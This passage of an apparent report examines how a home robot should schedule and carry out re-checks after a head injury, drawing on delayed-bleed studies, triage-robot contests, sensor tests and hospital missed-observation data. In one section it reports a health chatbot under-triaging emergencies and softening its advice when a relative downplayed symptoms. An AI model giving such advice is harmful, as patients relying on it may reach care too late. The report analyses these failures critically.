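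The theorem applies only if waiting for one measurement causes a greater loss than carrying out the choice, and it assumes that the unknown value stays fixed. That assumption fits the question of whether the person's slightly slurred speech is normal for them, since more listening gradually settles it. It doesn't fit a bleed that has not yet caused any signs, because a ninth check may find the first sign even after eight clear ones. For a developing injury, the falling onset hazard is the better reason to stop.

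The end of the period also affects decisions made shortly before it. Ludkovski and Sezer include the time remaining in their calculation because an observer with many chances left can wait longer than one with few. If the robot is unsure about an answer at the last planned check, it should extend the period or ask for advice rather than stop on schedule.

### Delayed bleeding in people who take anticoagulants

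Hospitals have tested a fixed observation period on a large group of patients. Anticoagulants make blood clot less easily, so doctors worry that a bleed could start or grow after a normal scan. Scandinavian guidelines from 2013 recommend that people who take these medicines have a scan after a head injury and then stay in hospital for at least 24 hours, even if the scan is normal. More recent guidance from NICE and from French and American doctors does not recommend routine observation.

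*The prevalence of clinically relevant delayed intracranial hemorrhage in head trauma patients* (André, Björkelund and colleagues, 2024) covers 2,362 head trauma visits to emergency departments in Skåne, southern Sweden. The median age was 84. Within 30 days, doctors had diagnosed 256 bleeds, 235 of them on the first scan. The other 21 were found after a normal first scan, but 16 of those patients had hit their head again in the meantime. That left five delayed bleeds, or 0.2% of visits.

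Doctors found all five after the recommended 24 hours, on days 4, 8, 11, 21 and 28 according to the paper's text, though its table gives day 7 instead of day 8. Nobody had brain surgery or intensive care. Two people died, both nursing home residents with dementia, one of them from an infection after fracture surgery.

These are dates of diagnosis, not of onset. The hospitals did not routinely repeat the scan, so a bleed found on day 11 may have begun on day 1, and we can't tell from these dates how fast such bleeds grow. The 24-hour rule is still inadequate, because the purpose of observation is to notice signs and nobody noticed any in time.

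Hospitals that repeat the scan find more bleeds. *Incidence and risk factors for delayed intracranial hemorrhage after mild brain injury* (Capsoni, Carpani and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,596 patients at three hospitals in northern Italy who had a second scan 12 to 24 hours after a normal first one. The second scan showed bleeding or a related change in 33 of them (2.1%). None of the 33 needed surgery or died of the bleed within 30 days. The study left out anyone who went home without a second scan, so the rate among all patients could be different.

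New symptoms during observation raised the odds of a bleed about fivefold, as did vomiting after the injury. But only 23 patients had new symptoms or other changes, and the reported odds suggest that about two of them had a bleed. The other 31 or so bleeds caused no new symptoms, so someone watching for symptoms would have missed nearly all the bleeds, though with little harm. A smaller American study, *Is it Time to Ditch the DICH (Delayed Intracranial Hemorrhage) Yet?* (Luciano, Marquez and colleagues, 2025), found one delayed bleed in 217 repeat scans. That patient took clopidogrel, an antiplatelet drug, not an anticoagulant.

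HTA syd's *Observation efter lätt huvudskada hos patienter med antikoagulantiabehandling* (2025) brings together 18 groups of patients, including those in Skåne.

| How the bleed came to light | Delayed bleeds | Serious outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| The patient got worse during about 24 hours of observation | 2 of 3,142 (0.06%) | 1 needed surgery, none died |
| A routine repeat scan at about 24 hours | 49 of 3,950 (1.2%) | 1 needed surgery, 1 died |
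| Diagnosis on days 2 to 30 | 21 of 6,203 (0.3%) | 6 needed surgery or intensive care, 5 died |

On these figures, a hospital would have to observe more than 1,500 people for a day to find one bleed by noticing that a patient had got worse. Both patients found this way took older, warfarin-type anticoagulants, while most patients in Skåne now take newer ones. Serious delayed bleeds were rare at any time but more common after the first day than during it. HTA syd also cites NICE's review of more than 70,000 patients, in which about 0.08% of people who took no anticoagulant had a delayed bleed, as did 0.11% to 0.14% of those who took one.

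A hospital in Kristiansand, Norway, stopped routine observation in 2024. Bahr, Visnes and Brommeland (2026), in *No delayed intracranial hemorrhage in head injury patients on oral anticoagulants*, report on 215 patients with a normal scan, 146 of whom went straight home or back to a care home. None was found to have a delayed bleed within 30 days. Two came back with headaches or dizziness, and their new scans were normal.

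This result is encouraging, but the group was small and carefully chosen. If the true rate of serious delayed bleeds were 0.08%, as in Skåne, a group of 215 would contain none about 84% of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs up to 1.7%. The hospital sent home only patients who were alert or nearly so, had no severe headache, vomiting, seizure, intoxication or sign of nerve damage, and were not also taking an antiplatelet medicine.

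All four hospital studies from 2024 to 2026 looked back through records, which contain only what someone noticed and wrote down. They might miss a delayed bleed in someone who became confused and died at home without a scan. André and colleagues reduced this problem by checking the national death register, while Bahr and colleagues relied on the records of the only emergency hospital in the area. HTA syd found no study directly comparing observation with going straight home. The evidence therefore shows that observation rarely finds a serious bleed, but not exactly how many people would be worse off without it.

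### What should replace the 24-hour period

These findings apply only after a normal scan. In Skåne, the first scan found 235 of the 240 known bleeds that came from the original injury, or 98%. Someone at home who has not had a scan could still have a bleed that a first scan would find, so the first hours matter most. The 40-year-old who fell off the step stool needs early, frequent checks. A person who takes anticoagulants needs to go to hospital, because the medicine is a red flag.

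Deciding what the robot should do is harder once that person comes home with a normal scan. It could check less often, over a longer period. If we spread the 21 late bleeds in 6,203 patients evenly over days 2 to 30, the onset hazard is about 1.2 in 10,000 per day. If each check does 0.05 units of harm and each day of delay does 100, the square-root formula gives one check about every three days.

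Ten such checks over a month would do 0.5 units of harm. About 0.14% of patients needed surgery or intensive care for a late bleed. If the checks found half of these bleeds in time and prevented 780 units of harm each time, the benefit would also be about 0.5 units per person. False alarms would then make the schedule slightly worse than doing nothing. The schedule makes sense mainly if it adds almost no burden, for example if the robot already talks to the person every day and can ask about headaches or unsteadiness.

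Written advice requires even fewer resources. HTA syd argues that people sent home after a normal scan should not need special supervision for the head injury, but that they and their relatives should know which symptoms to come back for. In three studies covering 1,404 patients, 22 came back because of a suspected delayed bleed, and 13 of them had one. That suggests people don't return for every headache, though HTA syd has very low confidence in these figures.

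Doing nothing is hard to justify when advice is so easy to get. Hospital observation, however, can harm older patients, who may catch an infection, become confused or fall again on the ward. HTA syd estimates that the 24-hour rule fills about eight beds all year round in southern Sweden, at a cost of 39 to 60 million kronor. A robot at home avoids most of these harms, but it could still wake an 84-year-old every two hours for very little benefit.

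For most people, the best replacement is therefore written advice, with the robot keeping a copy and referring to the symptoms listed. If the hospital gives specific instructions for the first night, the robot should follow them. Written advice works poorly for someone who can't recognise or report a symptom, as may have been true of the two people with dementia who died in Skåne. A light schedule of checks is easier to justify for someone in that position, and the robot should involve a relative or carer. Family and doctors should also discuss beforehand whether the person could withstand brain surgery, since finding a bleed helps less if nobody would treat it.

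The robot may be most useful for noticing another fall. In Skåne, 16 people had a new bleed after hitting their head again, compared with five who had a delayed bleed from the original injury. A person with dementia may not remember or report the second fall. If the robot sees one, it should treat it as a new injury and send the person back to hospital, even if they have just had a normal scan.

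## What a robot can learn from a check

A re-check is only as useful as the signs the robot can detect. At nine o'clock, the 40-year-old who fell off the step stool is reading on the sofa, and the robot comes to check on them. It should watch for a minute before speaking, since talking changes a person's breathing and posture. Then it can ask its questions and, if the person feels steady, ask them to walk a few steps.

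| Sign | What the robot can observe unaided | What it needs the person to do | What needs a clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alertness | Open eyes, movement | Wake and answer to their name | Testing the response to pressure if voice fails |
| Orientation | Almost nothing | Give the day, the place and an account of the fall | Testing memory and attention properly |
| Speech | Slurred or muddled talk | Repeat a sentence | Finding the cause |
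| Pupils | Rarely visible | Face a camera in good light | Testing and interpreting the reaction to light |
| Walking | Stumbling, leaning, dragging a foot | Walk, turn and come back | Testing strength and feeling |
| Vomiting | The sight or sound of it | Report any that happened out of view | Finding the cause |
| Headache | Perhaps a hand held to the head | Describe it and rate it | Finding the cause |
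| Breathing | Chest movement | Keep still | Judging an abnormal pattern |
| Heart rate | An estimate from skin colour or radar | Keep still | Interpreting it together with blood pressure |

A robot can check the most useful signs without touching the person, as long as the person cooperates. A person scores 15 on the Glasgow Coma Scale if their eyes open without prompting, they know who and where they are and what the date is, and they follow instructions. A robot can check all of this from across the room. It cannot complete the lower part of the scale, which includes the response to pressure on a fingernail, but it doesn't need to, because any score below 15 is a reason to call for help once the robot has properly woken the person.

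### Questions, speech and movement

"Are you okay?" is a poor question because a confused person can answer yes. "What were you doing on the stool?" is better because the robot saw the fall and can check the answer. It also tests for a gap in memory, which is a red flag. The robot should vary its questions so the person can't repeat an answer from half an hour earlier.

How a person speaks matters as well as what they say, and software can easily lose the way the words sounded. *A Multi-Robot Platform for Robotic Triage Combining Onboard Sensing and Foundation Models* (Hughes, Hussing and colleagues, 2025) describes robots built for the DARPA Triage Challenge, a three-year contest run by the American military's research agency in which robots found and assessed people acting as casualties. The system turns a casualty's speech into text, and a language model is used to assess whether the text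 is coherent. Someone who slurs "It's Tuesday" may produce the same text as someone who says it clearly, so a home robot should also compare the sound of the person's voice with earlier recordings.

The same system judges movement by tracking the person's joints over three video frames. That may be enough to show whether someone can move, but not whether they drift to one side as they cross a room. A walking test takes several seconds, and an unsteady person may fall again during it. The robot should clear the path, have the person stay near a wall, and skip the test if they feel dizzy, since new dizziness is already a reason to contact an advice line.

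Pupil checks are less useful than their place on hospital charts suggests. An epidural haematoma usually makes a person drowsy or confused before it widens a pupil, so normal pupils at one check are weak evidence that the person will stay well over the next few hours. Some healthy people also have pupils of slightly different sizes. A robot should call at once if a pupil has newly widened, but it should never cancel a call because both pupils look normal.

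Vomiting is easy to recognise, but it often happens in the bathroom, where the robot can't see it, so the robot should ask about it at every check. It should also ask about headache in the same words each time, for example on a scale from 0 to 10, so that it can compare the answers.

### Heart rate and breathing from a distance

A camera can estimate heart rate because each heartbeat slightly changes the colour of the skin. According to Infobae's *Un equipo universitario ganó USD 1,5 millones con perros robot y drones* (2026), the robot dogs that won the Triage Challenge point a high-resolution camera at the forehead and cheeks, and their software finds the frequency at which the colour varies. A 3D camera measures breathing from chest movement. This method won the contest's prize for vital signs.

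Hughes and colleagues had more trouble when they tested several methods against sensors worn by volunteers, who moved, lay down or covered their chests with their arms. One colour-based method often took about 45 seconds and frequently failed without a clear view of skin. Radar gave promising heart rates when the person sat still, but movement masked the signal, so the robot asked people to keep still first. For breathing, a thermal camera aimed at the nostrils agreed with a chest sensor about 90% of the time if the air was at least 5°F warmer or cooler than the person's breath and skin.

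A sensor that gives normal readings regardless of a person's condition would be especially dangerous in a robot that watches for change. In the first year of the contest, the team used a neural network that gave reasonable-looking heart rate readings. Hughes and colleagues later found that it tended to report 72 to 78 beats per minute whatever the true rate was. If a person's pulse fell from 75 to 50 during the evening, such a sensor could still show a steady, healthy rate. Designers should therefore test sensors on people whose heart rates are unusually high, unusually low, or changing.

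Heart rate and breathing usually change late after a head injury, when the pressure inside the skull is already high, so even an accurate reading has limited value. The robot should treat abnormal readings as a reason to call for help, but give normal readings much less weight than the person's ability to hold a clear conversation.

### What can hide or imitate deterioration

Sleep is the most common problem because a sleeping person and an unconscious one can look the same. If a re-check falls due while the person is asleep, the robot has to wake them and allow for the few minutes of slowness that are normal after waking. It can ask its questions, wait briefly and ask again. If the person is still not fully alert after a limit fixed in advance, perhaps five minutes, the robot should call for help. It should not let them go back to sleep because it is late, since drowsiness is one of the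 main signs of a bleed.

Alcohol can cause slurred speech, vomiting, unsteadiness and drowsiness. Intoxication is a red flag, so if the person is already drunk, the robot should call for help at once instead of watching and re-checking. Drinking during the observation period creates a similar problem, because alcohol offers a harmless explanation for any of these signs at a later check. The robot should ask the person not to drink until the period ends. If they drink anyway and then start to slur their speech, it should assume that the injury may be the cause.

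Someone with dementia may not know the date even on a good day, so a fixed pass mark would make the robot call for help after every bump. Dropping the question would leave the robot with little to check, but it can ask about things this person normally knows, such as a daughter's name or the way to the kitchen. A relative or carer can often notice a change that no standard question would reveal. If nobody knows what is normal for the person, the robot has good reason to ask for advice early.

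A deaf person may fail to answer only because they did not hear the question, particularly at night with their hearing aids out. The robot can flash a light, show the question on a screen or ask someone to touch the person's shoulder. It should find out in advance, while the person is well, which method works. If the person responds to none of them, that is much stronger evidence that something is wrong than silence after a spoken question.

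Answering in a second language can make a person seem more or less confused than they are. They may search for words or give short replies, and speech-recognition software may make more mistakes with their accent. But a few stock phrases, such as "I'm fine, thank you", can hide confusion. The robot should ask in the language the person speaks best. If it can't, it should involve someone who can.

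### Why change tells more than one reading

People differ so much that a normal reading for one person can be a serious decline for another. As an invented example, suppose people take an average of 2 seconds to answer a simple question. Their usual times have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1 second, but one person's times vary by only 0.3 seconds between checks. A bleed then slows someone from 2 seconds to 3.

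If the robot knows only that the person took 3 seconds to answer, that is weak evidence of injury, because about 17% of uninjured people would be at least that slow. If it also knows that the same person took 2 seconds an hour ago, the 1-second slowdown is much stronger evidence. The difference between two readings from an uninjured person has a standard deviation of 0.3 × √2, or about 0.42 seconds, so fewer than 1% would slow down that much by chance.

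The comparison depends on a good baseline, and a reading taken just after the fall may already include the effects of concussion, shock or a bleed. A robot that has been in the person's home for months has an advantage over a paramedic because it may have recordings of ordinary evenings. It should compare a reading at ten o'clock tonight with readings at ten o'clock on other nights, when the person was also tired.

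The robot should compare every check with the original baseline as well as with the previous check. If each answer is 0.2 seconds slower than the last, no single change looks unusual, but after five checks the person is answering a second slower than at baseline.

A good baseline does not override the red flags. A headache of 3 out of 10 that has not changed all evening is still a persistent headache, and anyone who vomits needs to go to hospital even if they often vomit. Comparing with a baseline helps with signs that vary between healthy people, such as how fast they speak and whether they know the date.

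### When a relative plays the signs down

Relatives can tell the robot how the person normally behaves, but they can also talk it out of calling for help. "He's always like this in the evening" might accurately describe a man with dementia, or it might be a hopeful guess about a man with a bleed. Seeing the person get up and make tea can falsely reassure a relative, just as it can the robot.

The robot can reduce this risk by asking for facts instead of opinions. "Did he know what day it was this morning?" is more useful than "Does he seem all right to you?" It should record its own findings before asking anyone to explain them. If a relative is worried, the robot should treat that as a reason to act more urgently, but it should not cancel an escalation trigger because a relative is calm. If the person being checked refuses help, that raises a separate question about consent, but it is not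 evidence that they are uninjured.

### Robots that approach and ask

Several robots, including Meng and colleagues' robot dog, can already approach an injured person and start a conversation. *Can AI turn a robot dog into a first responder?* (WTOP News, 2025) describes one from the University of Maryland that talks more and carries a language model on board. In a demonstration, it approached a mannequin with a simulated gunshot wound, said it was there to help and asked what had happened. It can also shout for a medic.

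Tucker (2026) reports in *When a Catastrophe Is Too Big or Dangerous, Send in* on a larger exercise with the same team's robots at a mock motorway pile-up in Virginia. Drones and robot dogs had ten minutes to find and photograph about two dozen casualties before two medics entered. The medics saw the casualties' locations and assessments on tablets. While treating a manikin with a severed arm, one medic cut away its clothes and found heavy bleeding from the upper thigh.

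Pictures sent to a carer have the same limits as a photograph taken at a crash site. A picture can show blood, an odd posture or a person still on the floor, but not a wound under clothing, a headache or confusion. A picture of the person on the sofa would show someone reading. A carer would learn more from a short video call in which the person has to answer questions.

These demonstrations show that a robot can reach someone, talk to them and pass on what it finds. Meng and colleagues tested timers and rules, and neither the mannequin nor the pile-up demonstration measured how often a robot correctly tells a person with a slow bleed from one without. A useful test for the home would also need to include people who fall asleep, misunderstand the question or insist that they are fine.

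### A network that fills in missing readings

Team Chiron, a Carnegie Mellon University team in the Triage Challenge, measured its accuracy in more detail. Its robots used cameras, a microphone, radar, laser scanning and thermal imaging to examine casualties from a distance. A separate program assessed each of nine items: severe bleeding, breathing trouble, injuries to four parts of the body, and the state of the eyes, speech and movement. These programs often produced no result, for example because smoke or debris blocked the view.

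The team combined the results in a Bayesian network. This is a diagram in which each arrow links a cause to a possible effect, with a table showing how likely each effect is. The probability of a complete set of findings is the product of the entries for each item, given its direct causes:

P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = ∏ P(Xᵢ | causes of Xᵢ)

Engineers had no suitable records of real disasters to learn these probabilities from, so they interviewed three emergency medicine experts and converted their answers into probabilities. They gave a strong link, such as severe bleeding after the loss of a leg, a value of 0.8 to 0.95, and a moderate one 0.4 to 0.6. They set the probability of closed eyes at 0.7 if the head had a wound.

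The robot can then use the network to infer a cause from its effect. Suppose 20% of casualties have a head wound, and that 70% of those with a head wound and 10% of those without one have their eyes closed. If the robot sees closed eyes but can't see the head, the chance of a head wound is (0.2 × 0.7)/(0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1), or about 64%. When an item is missing, the calculation includes every possible value, weighted by its probability.

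Such a network would need different numbers for a home. At midnight nearly everyone's eyes are closed, injured or not. If 95% of people in both groups have their eyes closed, closed eyes leave the chance of a head wound at 20%. A robot that kept the disaster figures would treat ordinary sleep as strong evidence of injury.

Conflicting readings are harder to handle than missing ones. *Multimodal Bayesian Network for Robust Assessment of Casualties in Autonomous Triage* (Rusiecki, Morales and colleagues, 2025) explains that the network treats a label from one of the programs as certain. The network can use that label to infer other items, but it cannot infer that the label is wrong. *A Bayesian Reasoning Framework for Robotic Systems in Autonomous Casualty Triage* (Rusiecki, Morales and colleagues, 2026) describes the inputs as uncertain evidence and presents the network as a way to resolve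 contradictions, but acknowledges that the current version still takes the labels as direct evidence.

When a home robot re-checks someone, it should use each sensor's known error rate, so that one faulty reading cannot clear the person. Suppose other signs put the chance that someone is confused at 50%, and the speech program then reports normal speech. If the program reports this for 90% of clear-headed people and 40% of confused ones, the chance of confusion falls to about 31%. If the robot treats the report as certain, it puts the chance at zero.

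The team compared its results with and without the network on 20 casualties, played by volunteers and manikins, in two runs of the contest's first round. Each casualty had nine items to judge, for a total of 180.

| | Separate programs | With the network |
|---|---|---|
| Items answered, out of 180 | 55 | 171 |
| Items correct, out of 180 | 25 (14%) | 96 (53%) |
| Eyes, speech and movement correct, out of 60 | 3 | 23 |
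| Points in the first run, out of 132 | 25 | 61 |
| Points in the second run, out of 108 | 16 | 45 |

Each casualty was worth up to 12 points. A correct judgement on severe bleeding or breathing trouble earned four points in the first half of the run and two later, so the scoring favoured a fast first assessment. Judgements on injuries and alertness earned up to two points each.

Most of the improvement came from the system answering more questions. Its accuracy on the ones it attempted rose only from a little under half to 56%. If the network left the original 55 answers alone, 71 of the 116 answers it added were right, or 61%. The added answers are useful when a medic has dozens of casualties and would otherwise know nothing about most of them.

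It is less useful for someone on a sofa. Eyes, speech and movement matter most after a head injury, and even with the network the system got only 23 of 60 right. The robot also should not count an inferred answer as a completed check. If the person has not spoken, for example, a network might rate their speech as probably normal because most people's is.

Rusiecki and colleagues also left out a third run because of a hardware failure. This is reasonable for judging the network, but how often the whole robot fails matters to anyone who depends on it.

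### Whether the contest scored reassessment

The contest scored reassessment in two ways. In the 2025 round, DARPA's rules allowed one update per casualty. A team earned extra points for an item only if its first assessment was correct, the casualty's condition then changed, and the update was also correct. For example, correctly reporting breathing trouble that developed after the first report was worth four points. This rewarded a robot for noticing change, which is the purpose of a re-check.

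But the rule was a poor measure of false alarms. A team earned nothing for correctly reporting that a casualty was unchanged. It lost points for wrong answers, but its total for an update could not fall below zero, so a team with no points to lose on that update could guess without penalty. DARPA's *Systems Competition* page lists the teams' total scores for 2025, from 728 to 0, without separate figures for reassessment, so the totals can't show how well any robot detected deterioration.

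The November 2026 final used another method. In most of the individual tests, DARPA's *Systems Competition Rules* (2026) allowed only one report on each item and no revisions. In the runs where robots worked with medics, casualties began to get worse or better after ten minutes. Teams could change a casualty's evacuation priority as often as they liked, and judges compared the last priority with the casualty's condition in the final five minutes. This comparison counted for 15% of the score and rewarded an up-to-date priority, but a robot that looked once, near the end, could earn as many of these points as one that had followed the casualty throughout.

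RoboScout, the winning team from Maryland, found people whose condition had changed. TecnoAndroid's *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot* reports that the team stopped treatment five minutes before the end of the final to review its priorities, and found three cases of hidden internal bleeding. UA.News' *Zespół z Maryland wygrał 1,5 mln dolarów w konkursie DARPA* adds that these casualties had seemed stable at first. RoboScout beat a very fast drone team that could assess each casualty only once.

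This is the closest the contest came to a lucid interval, and it supports looking again at people who seemed well. But there were only three cases, and the reports don't include how many worsening casualties the team missed or whether a robot or a medic noticed the change first. The semi-final runs lasted 25 minutes, far less than an evening at home, and human operators controlled the robots for almost 40% of each run.

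The contest's definitions would be dangerous in a home. They give the lowest evacuation priority to anyone who can walk, and count alertness as abnormal only if both speech and movement are abnormal. A confused person walking around the kitchen would therefore have the lowest priority, while a deaf person asleep on the sofa who neither moved nor answered two spoken prompts would have the highest. The rules make sense when two medics have to find which of dozens of casualties will die within minutes, but a home robot has one person to watch and much more time to ask questions.

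The casualties were also healthy people acting. They got worse when instructed through earpieces, and DARPA used athletes on exercise bikes to provide fast heart rates. Other projects have the same difficulty. *ATRACT* (Ahmad, Pina and colleagues, 2026) combined drone video with chest sensors and correctly classified 85.7% of actions such as limping, crawling and collapsing. Healthy cadets acted the injuries, and software altered some of their vital signs to resemble those of intensive care patients. Nobody knows whether the early, uneven signs of a real bleed would look like acted ones on camera.

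### AI advice on urgency

A robot could also send its findings to a medical chatbot and ask what to do. In February 2026, *Nature Medicine* published a test of how well ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's version of ChatGPT for health questions, gives such advice. Researchers wrote 60 short case descriptions, varied details such as what relatives said, and collected 960 responses. They compared the chatbot's advice with doctors' judgement of how urgently each patient needed care.

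ChatGPT Health gave advice that was not urgent enough in 52% of the emergencies. For people who needed an emergency department, its advice was often to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. That defers the decision with no re-check in between. A person with a head injury could follow the advice exactly and still get help too late.

The advice also became less urgent when a relative in the vignette played the symptoms down. A home robot would often face this problem, because its report to the chatbot might include both "slower to answer than at nine" and "his wife says he's just tired". A designer could have the robot ask for advice twice, with and without the relative's opinion, and follow the more urgent answer.

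OpenAI replied that the study did not reflect how people normally use ChatGPT Health, and that it keeps updating the model. Critics of the format also point out that a vignette is fixed, while a real user can add details and a chatbot can ask for them. *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure in the assessment of consumer health AI* (2026) tested this objection on five general-purpose models. They did somewhat better with ordinary patient messages than with exam-style questions, and some models that chose the wrong option for an asthma emergency gave the right advice in their own words. The paper did not test ChatGPT Health, so it can't show how much of the 52% was due to the format.

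The criticism is weaker for a robot than for a person using a chatbot. A robot may well send a structured summary and require one of a few fixed answers, such as "watch", "advice line" or "ambulance", which is close to the format that caused trouble. Sending the same findings again may not help, because the model's answer will probably be wrong again.

Microsoft reported a much better result in October 2026, in a study published in *Science*. *Building Medical Superintelligence* describes how its system, MAI-DxO, worked through simulated cases by choosing which questions to ask and tests to order. It diagnosed 83% of very hard published cases correctly, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

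The two studies measured different skills, so their results are compatible. ChatGPT Health had to judge how soon someone needed care, using a description written by others. MAI-DxO had to diagnose the patient and could gather more information first. A system might be excellent at naming a disease once it has a scan, yet poor at deciding whether someone with a mild headache needs a scan tonight. The home robot has to make the second decision, and it cannot order a scan itself.

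MAI-DxO's success still suggests that a robot should learn more from a re-check if it chooses each question based on the last answer instead of reading out a fixed list. If the person hesitates over the date, for example, it could ask about the fall, listen for slurring and then ask them to stand. The escalation triggers should stay fixed so that a long conversation doesn't delay a call for help.

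Neither study tested re-checking over hours. In both, the system judged a case and gave an answer, but didn't have to return later, detect a change in the same person and reconsider its earlier advice. A suitable test would present each person at nine, ten and eleven o'clock, with some getting worse, some staying the same and some only getting tired. It would measure how soon the system called for help for those who were getting worse and how often it called for help for the others.

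## Making sure a deferred decision is taken

A robot can ask good questions at well-chosen times and still fail the person if one of the checks never happens. The person may then be worse off than with no robot, because they might otherwise have asked a neighbour to stay.

### How watching turns into neglect

Suppose the robot plans to check at 8:30 on the 40-year-old who fell off the step stool. Its battery may run out first, or a closed door may block its way. The internet connection may drop, so that the robot notices the person is confused but cannot report it. At 8:25 the person may ask it to unload the dishwasher, and the new task may replace the check in its schedule.

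A run of clear checks can gradually lead the robot to neglect later ones, because each clear result lowers the calculated risk and makes the next check seem less worthwhile. This reasoning is correct up to a point, but the lower figure is valid only if the checks took place. If the robot skips the ten o'clock check and its software treats the missing result as "no signs", the calculated risk keeps falling without any new evidence. The robot should record a missed check as missed, and lengthen the gaps between checks only if the original plan allowed for that.

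### Missed checks in hospitals

Hospital wards miss many checks even though they have trained staff and written schedules. *The association between nurse staffing levels and the timeliness of vital signs* (Redfern, Griffiths and colleagues, 2019) analysed almost 2.9 million sets of observations from 32 wards of one English hospital. Each patient's last score on a scale of abnormal vital signs determined when the next set was due. A check counted as late if it was overdue by more than 33% of the planned interval, and as missed if overdue by more than 67%. An hourly check was late after about 80 minutes and missed after about 100.

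| | Late (including missed) | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 31.3% | 17.1% |
| Sickest patients | 53.5% | 44% |
| Sickest patients on the ward that took head injuries | 44.4% | 35.9% |

Part of the difference between the sickest patients and the rest comes from how a missed check is defined. A half-hourly check counts as missed when it is 20 minutes overdue, but a 12-hourly check only when it is eight hours overdue. Even so, a 20-minute delay can matter a great deal to someone who is getting worse quickly.

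One more hour of registered nursing per patient per day was associated with a rate of missed checks only about 2% lower, which would reduce 17.1% to about 16.8%. Reminders don't fully solve the problem either. *Impact of using data from electronic protocols in nursing performance management* describes a hospital whose handheld devices show a white clock as a check approaches, an amber one when it is due and a red one when it is 30% overdue. The timing of checks still varied between day and night after the hospital introduced the devices.

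Staff also fail to act on abnormal results. Many hospitals have an emergency team that ward staff should call when a patient's vital signs cross a set limit. *Multi-Tiered Observation and Response Charts* reports that staff failed to respond to a documented trigger in about 22% of team calls, and links this failure to more deaths and unplanned intensive care admissions. In a trial cited in *Performance of the Afferent Limb of Rapid Response Systems*, records showed a call for only 30% of the patients who met the criteria before they went to intensive care.

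According to *Vital sign assessment and nursing interventions in medical and surgical patients*, earlier studies found no emergency call in 32% to 39% of cases of dangerously low blood pressure and 36% to 65% of cases of low oxygen. Among the patients in its own study, a moderate drop in consciousness was associated with a lower chance of an emergency call, which is worrying for anyone watching a head injury.

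These rates are hard to compare because the studies count different things, and some of the nurses who did not call may have had good reasons. But the rates show that a written trigger is not enough to ensure a call if someone still has to decide whether to act on it. A robot can avoid that decision by calling automatically when it finds a trigger.

### The deferral record

Before it starts to wait, the robot can write its plan as a deferral record with eight entries. The table lists the entries for the running case.

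| Entry | Running case |
|---|---|
| Suspected injuries | Slow bleed inside the skull; concussion |
| Time of injury | 8:00 p.m., seen by the robot; fall of about half a metre |
| Baseline | At 8:03, fully awake, knew the day, described the fall, spoke and walked as usual, no headache |
| Next check | 8:30, then every half hour |
| Triggers | Ambulance: cannot be fully woken, seizure, new trouble with speech, balance, sight or strength. Emergency department: any vomiting, persistent headache, memory gap, changed behaviour |
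| End time | 2:00 a.m., if the last check is clear; written advice applies until 8:00 p.m. |
| Who has been told | The neighbour, at 8:04, who has a key, will look in at ten and will keep their phone on overnight |
| If a check fails | Default call, reaching 999 within ten minutes |

If the robot cannot fill in one of the last two entries, it has found a problem while there is still time to solve it. For example, if the neighbour is about to go out for the night, the robot should name someone else or ring the advice line.

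After each clear check, the robot records the result below the baseline and sets the time of the next check. It leaves the triggers unchanged so that later checks use the same standard as the first. NICE similarly tells hospital staff to use a standard head injury form whose format stays the same wherever in the hospital the patient goes.

The record should be short. *Multidisciplinary approach to reducing falls for people with dementia* describes a ward project in which a senior staff member was meant to check on every shift that colleagues were watching patients as planned, but these audits were often missed. After the team shortened and clarified the audit form, staff completed it on every shift of a one-week test, though a week is too short to show that the improvement lasted.

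One system should also be clearly in charge of re-checking the person. *London Trauma Conference 2015* (Hunter, Sage and colleagues, 2015) reports that a Cornish hospital observed head-injury patients poorly when they were spread over several wards, and better after it kept stable ones in a single unit for the first 24 hours. A robot, a smart speaker and a visiting daughter in the same home could similarly each leave the checking to the others.

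### The default call, step by step

The robot might need to make a default call because nobody answers from behind a locked bathroom door. If the robot reaches the person and cannot rouse them at all, it has completed the check and found a red flag, so it should call an ambulance at once. For a failed check at 9:30, the steps might be:

1. At 9:30, the robot says the person's name and asks a question that needs a real answer.
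2. At 9:32, it tries another way, such as ringing their phone, flashing a light or going round to another door.
3. At 9:35, it rings the neighbour and asks them to go in with the key. If the neighbour doesn't pick up within a minute, it goes straight to the next step.
4. At 9:40, unless someone has seen the person and reported back, it calls 999, reads out the record and keeps trying to reach them.

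These times have to fit the treatable window. In the earlier example, the robot had to call within 50 minutes of the first sign. If a sign appears just after the nine o'clock check, 30 of those minutes will have passed by 9:30. The four steps take another ten, leaving ten. If the robot then waited 15 more minutes before calling 999, it would be too late for that person.

A robot with a dead battery can't do any of this, so a second timer has to run somewhere else, such as at a monitoring centre. The robot resets it after each completed check. If no reset arrives by 9:35, the centre rings the person, then the neighbour, then 999. A broadband fault would set off the same sequence, but a brief phone call would usually be enough to identify the false alarm. The robot should not start watching until the centre confirms that the timer is running.

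### Quick defaults and false alarms

Most failed checks will have a harmless cause, such as the person being in the bath or wearing headphones. Suppose 5% of checks fail for such reasons, retrying for five minutes resolves four-fifths of these, and the neighbour resolves nine-tenths of the rest within another five minutes. The table covers the 12 checks from 8:30 to 2:00. It uses the same harm units as before and assumes a 1% chance of a bleed and 100 units of harm per hour of delay. All the figures are invented.

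| What the robot does after a failed check | Evenings with a needless ambulance | Harm from needless calls | Most harm from delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls 999 at once | 46% | 9.2 | 0 |
| Retries for 5 minutes, then calls 999 | 11% | 2.3 | 0.08 |
| Retries, gives the neighbour 5 minutes, then calls 999 | 1.2% | 0.2 | 0.17 |

The quickest default is by far the worst here. Watching had an expected harm of 4.97 at this level of risk, and adding 9.2 would make it worse than doing nothing, which has an expected harm of 10. Troubling the neighbour, counted as 2 units each time, adds only about 0.2 to the last row.

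The result depends on the neighbour being able to come. If nobody has a key, the third row is unavailable, and the robot should do more to prevent failed checks. For example, it can ask the person to leave the bathroom door unlocked, or to have a bath straight after a check rather than just before one.

### Care devices linked to a staffed centre

Some existing services, such as the South Korean care robots and smart speakers, already have people answering alarms day and night. Herald Corp describes a man in his eighties in Daejeon who fell out of bed and broke a bone. He could not reach his phone, and a relative in the home was hard of hearing and could not respond. He said "Aria, help me" to a speaker, and emergency crews came. In Gumi, a man in his seventies felt dizzy and shaky from dangerously low blood sugar and shouted to his speaker in time.

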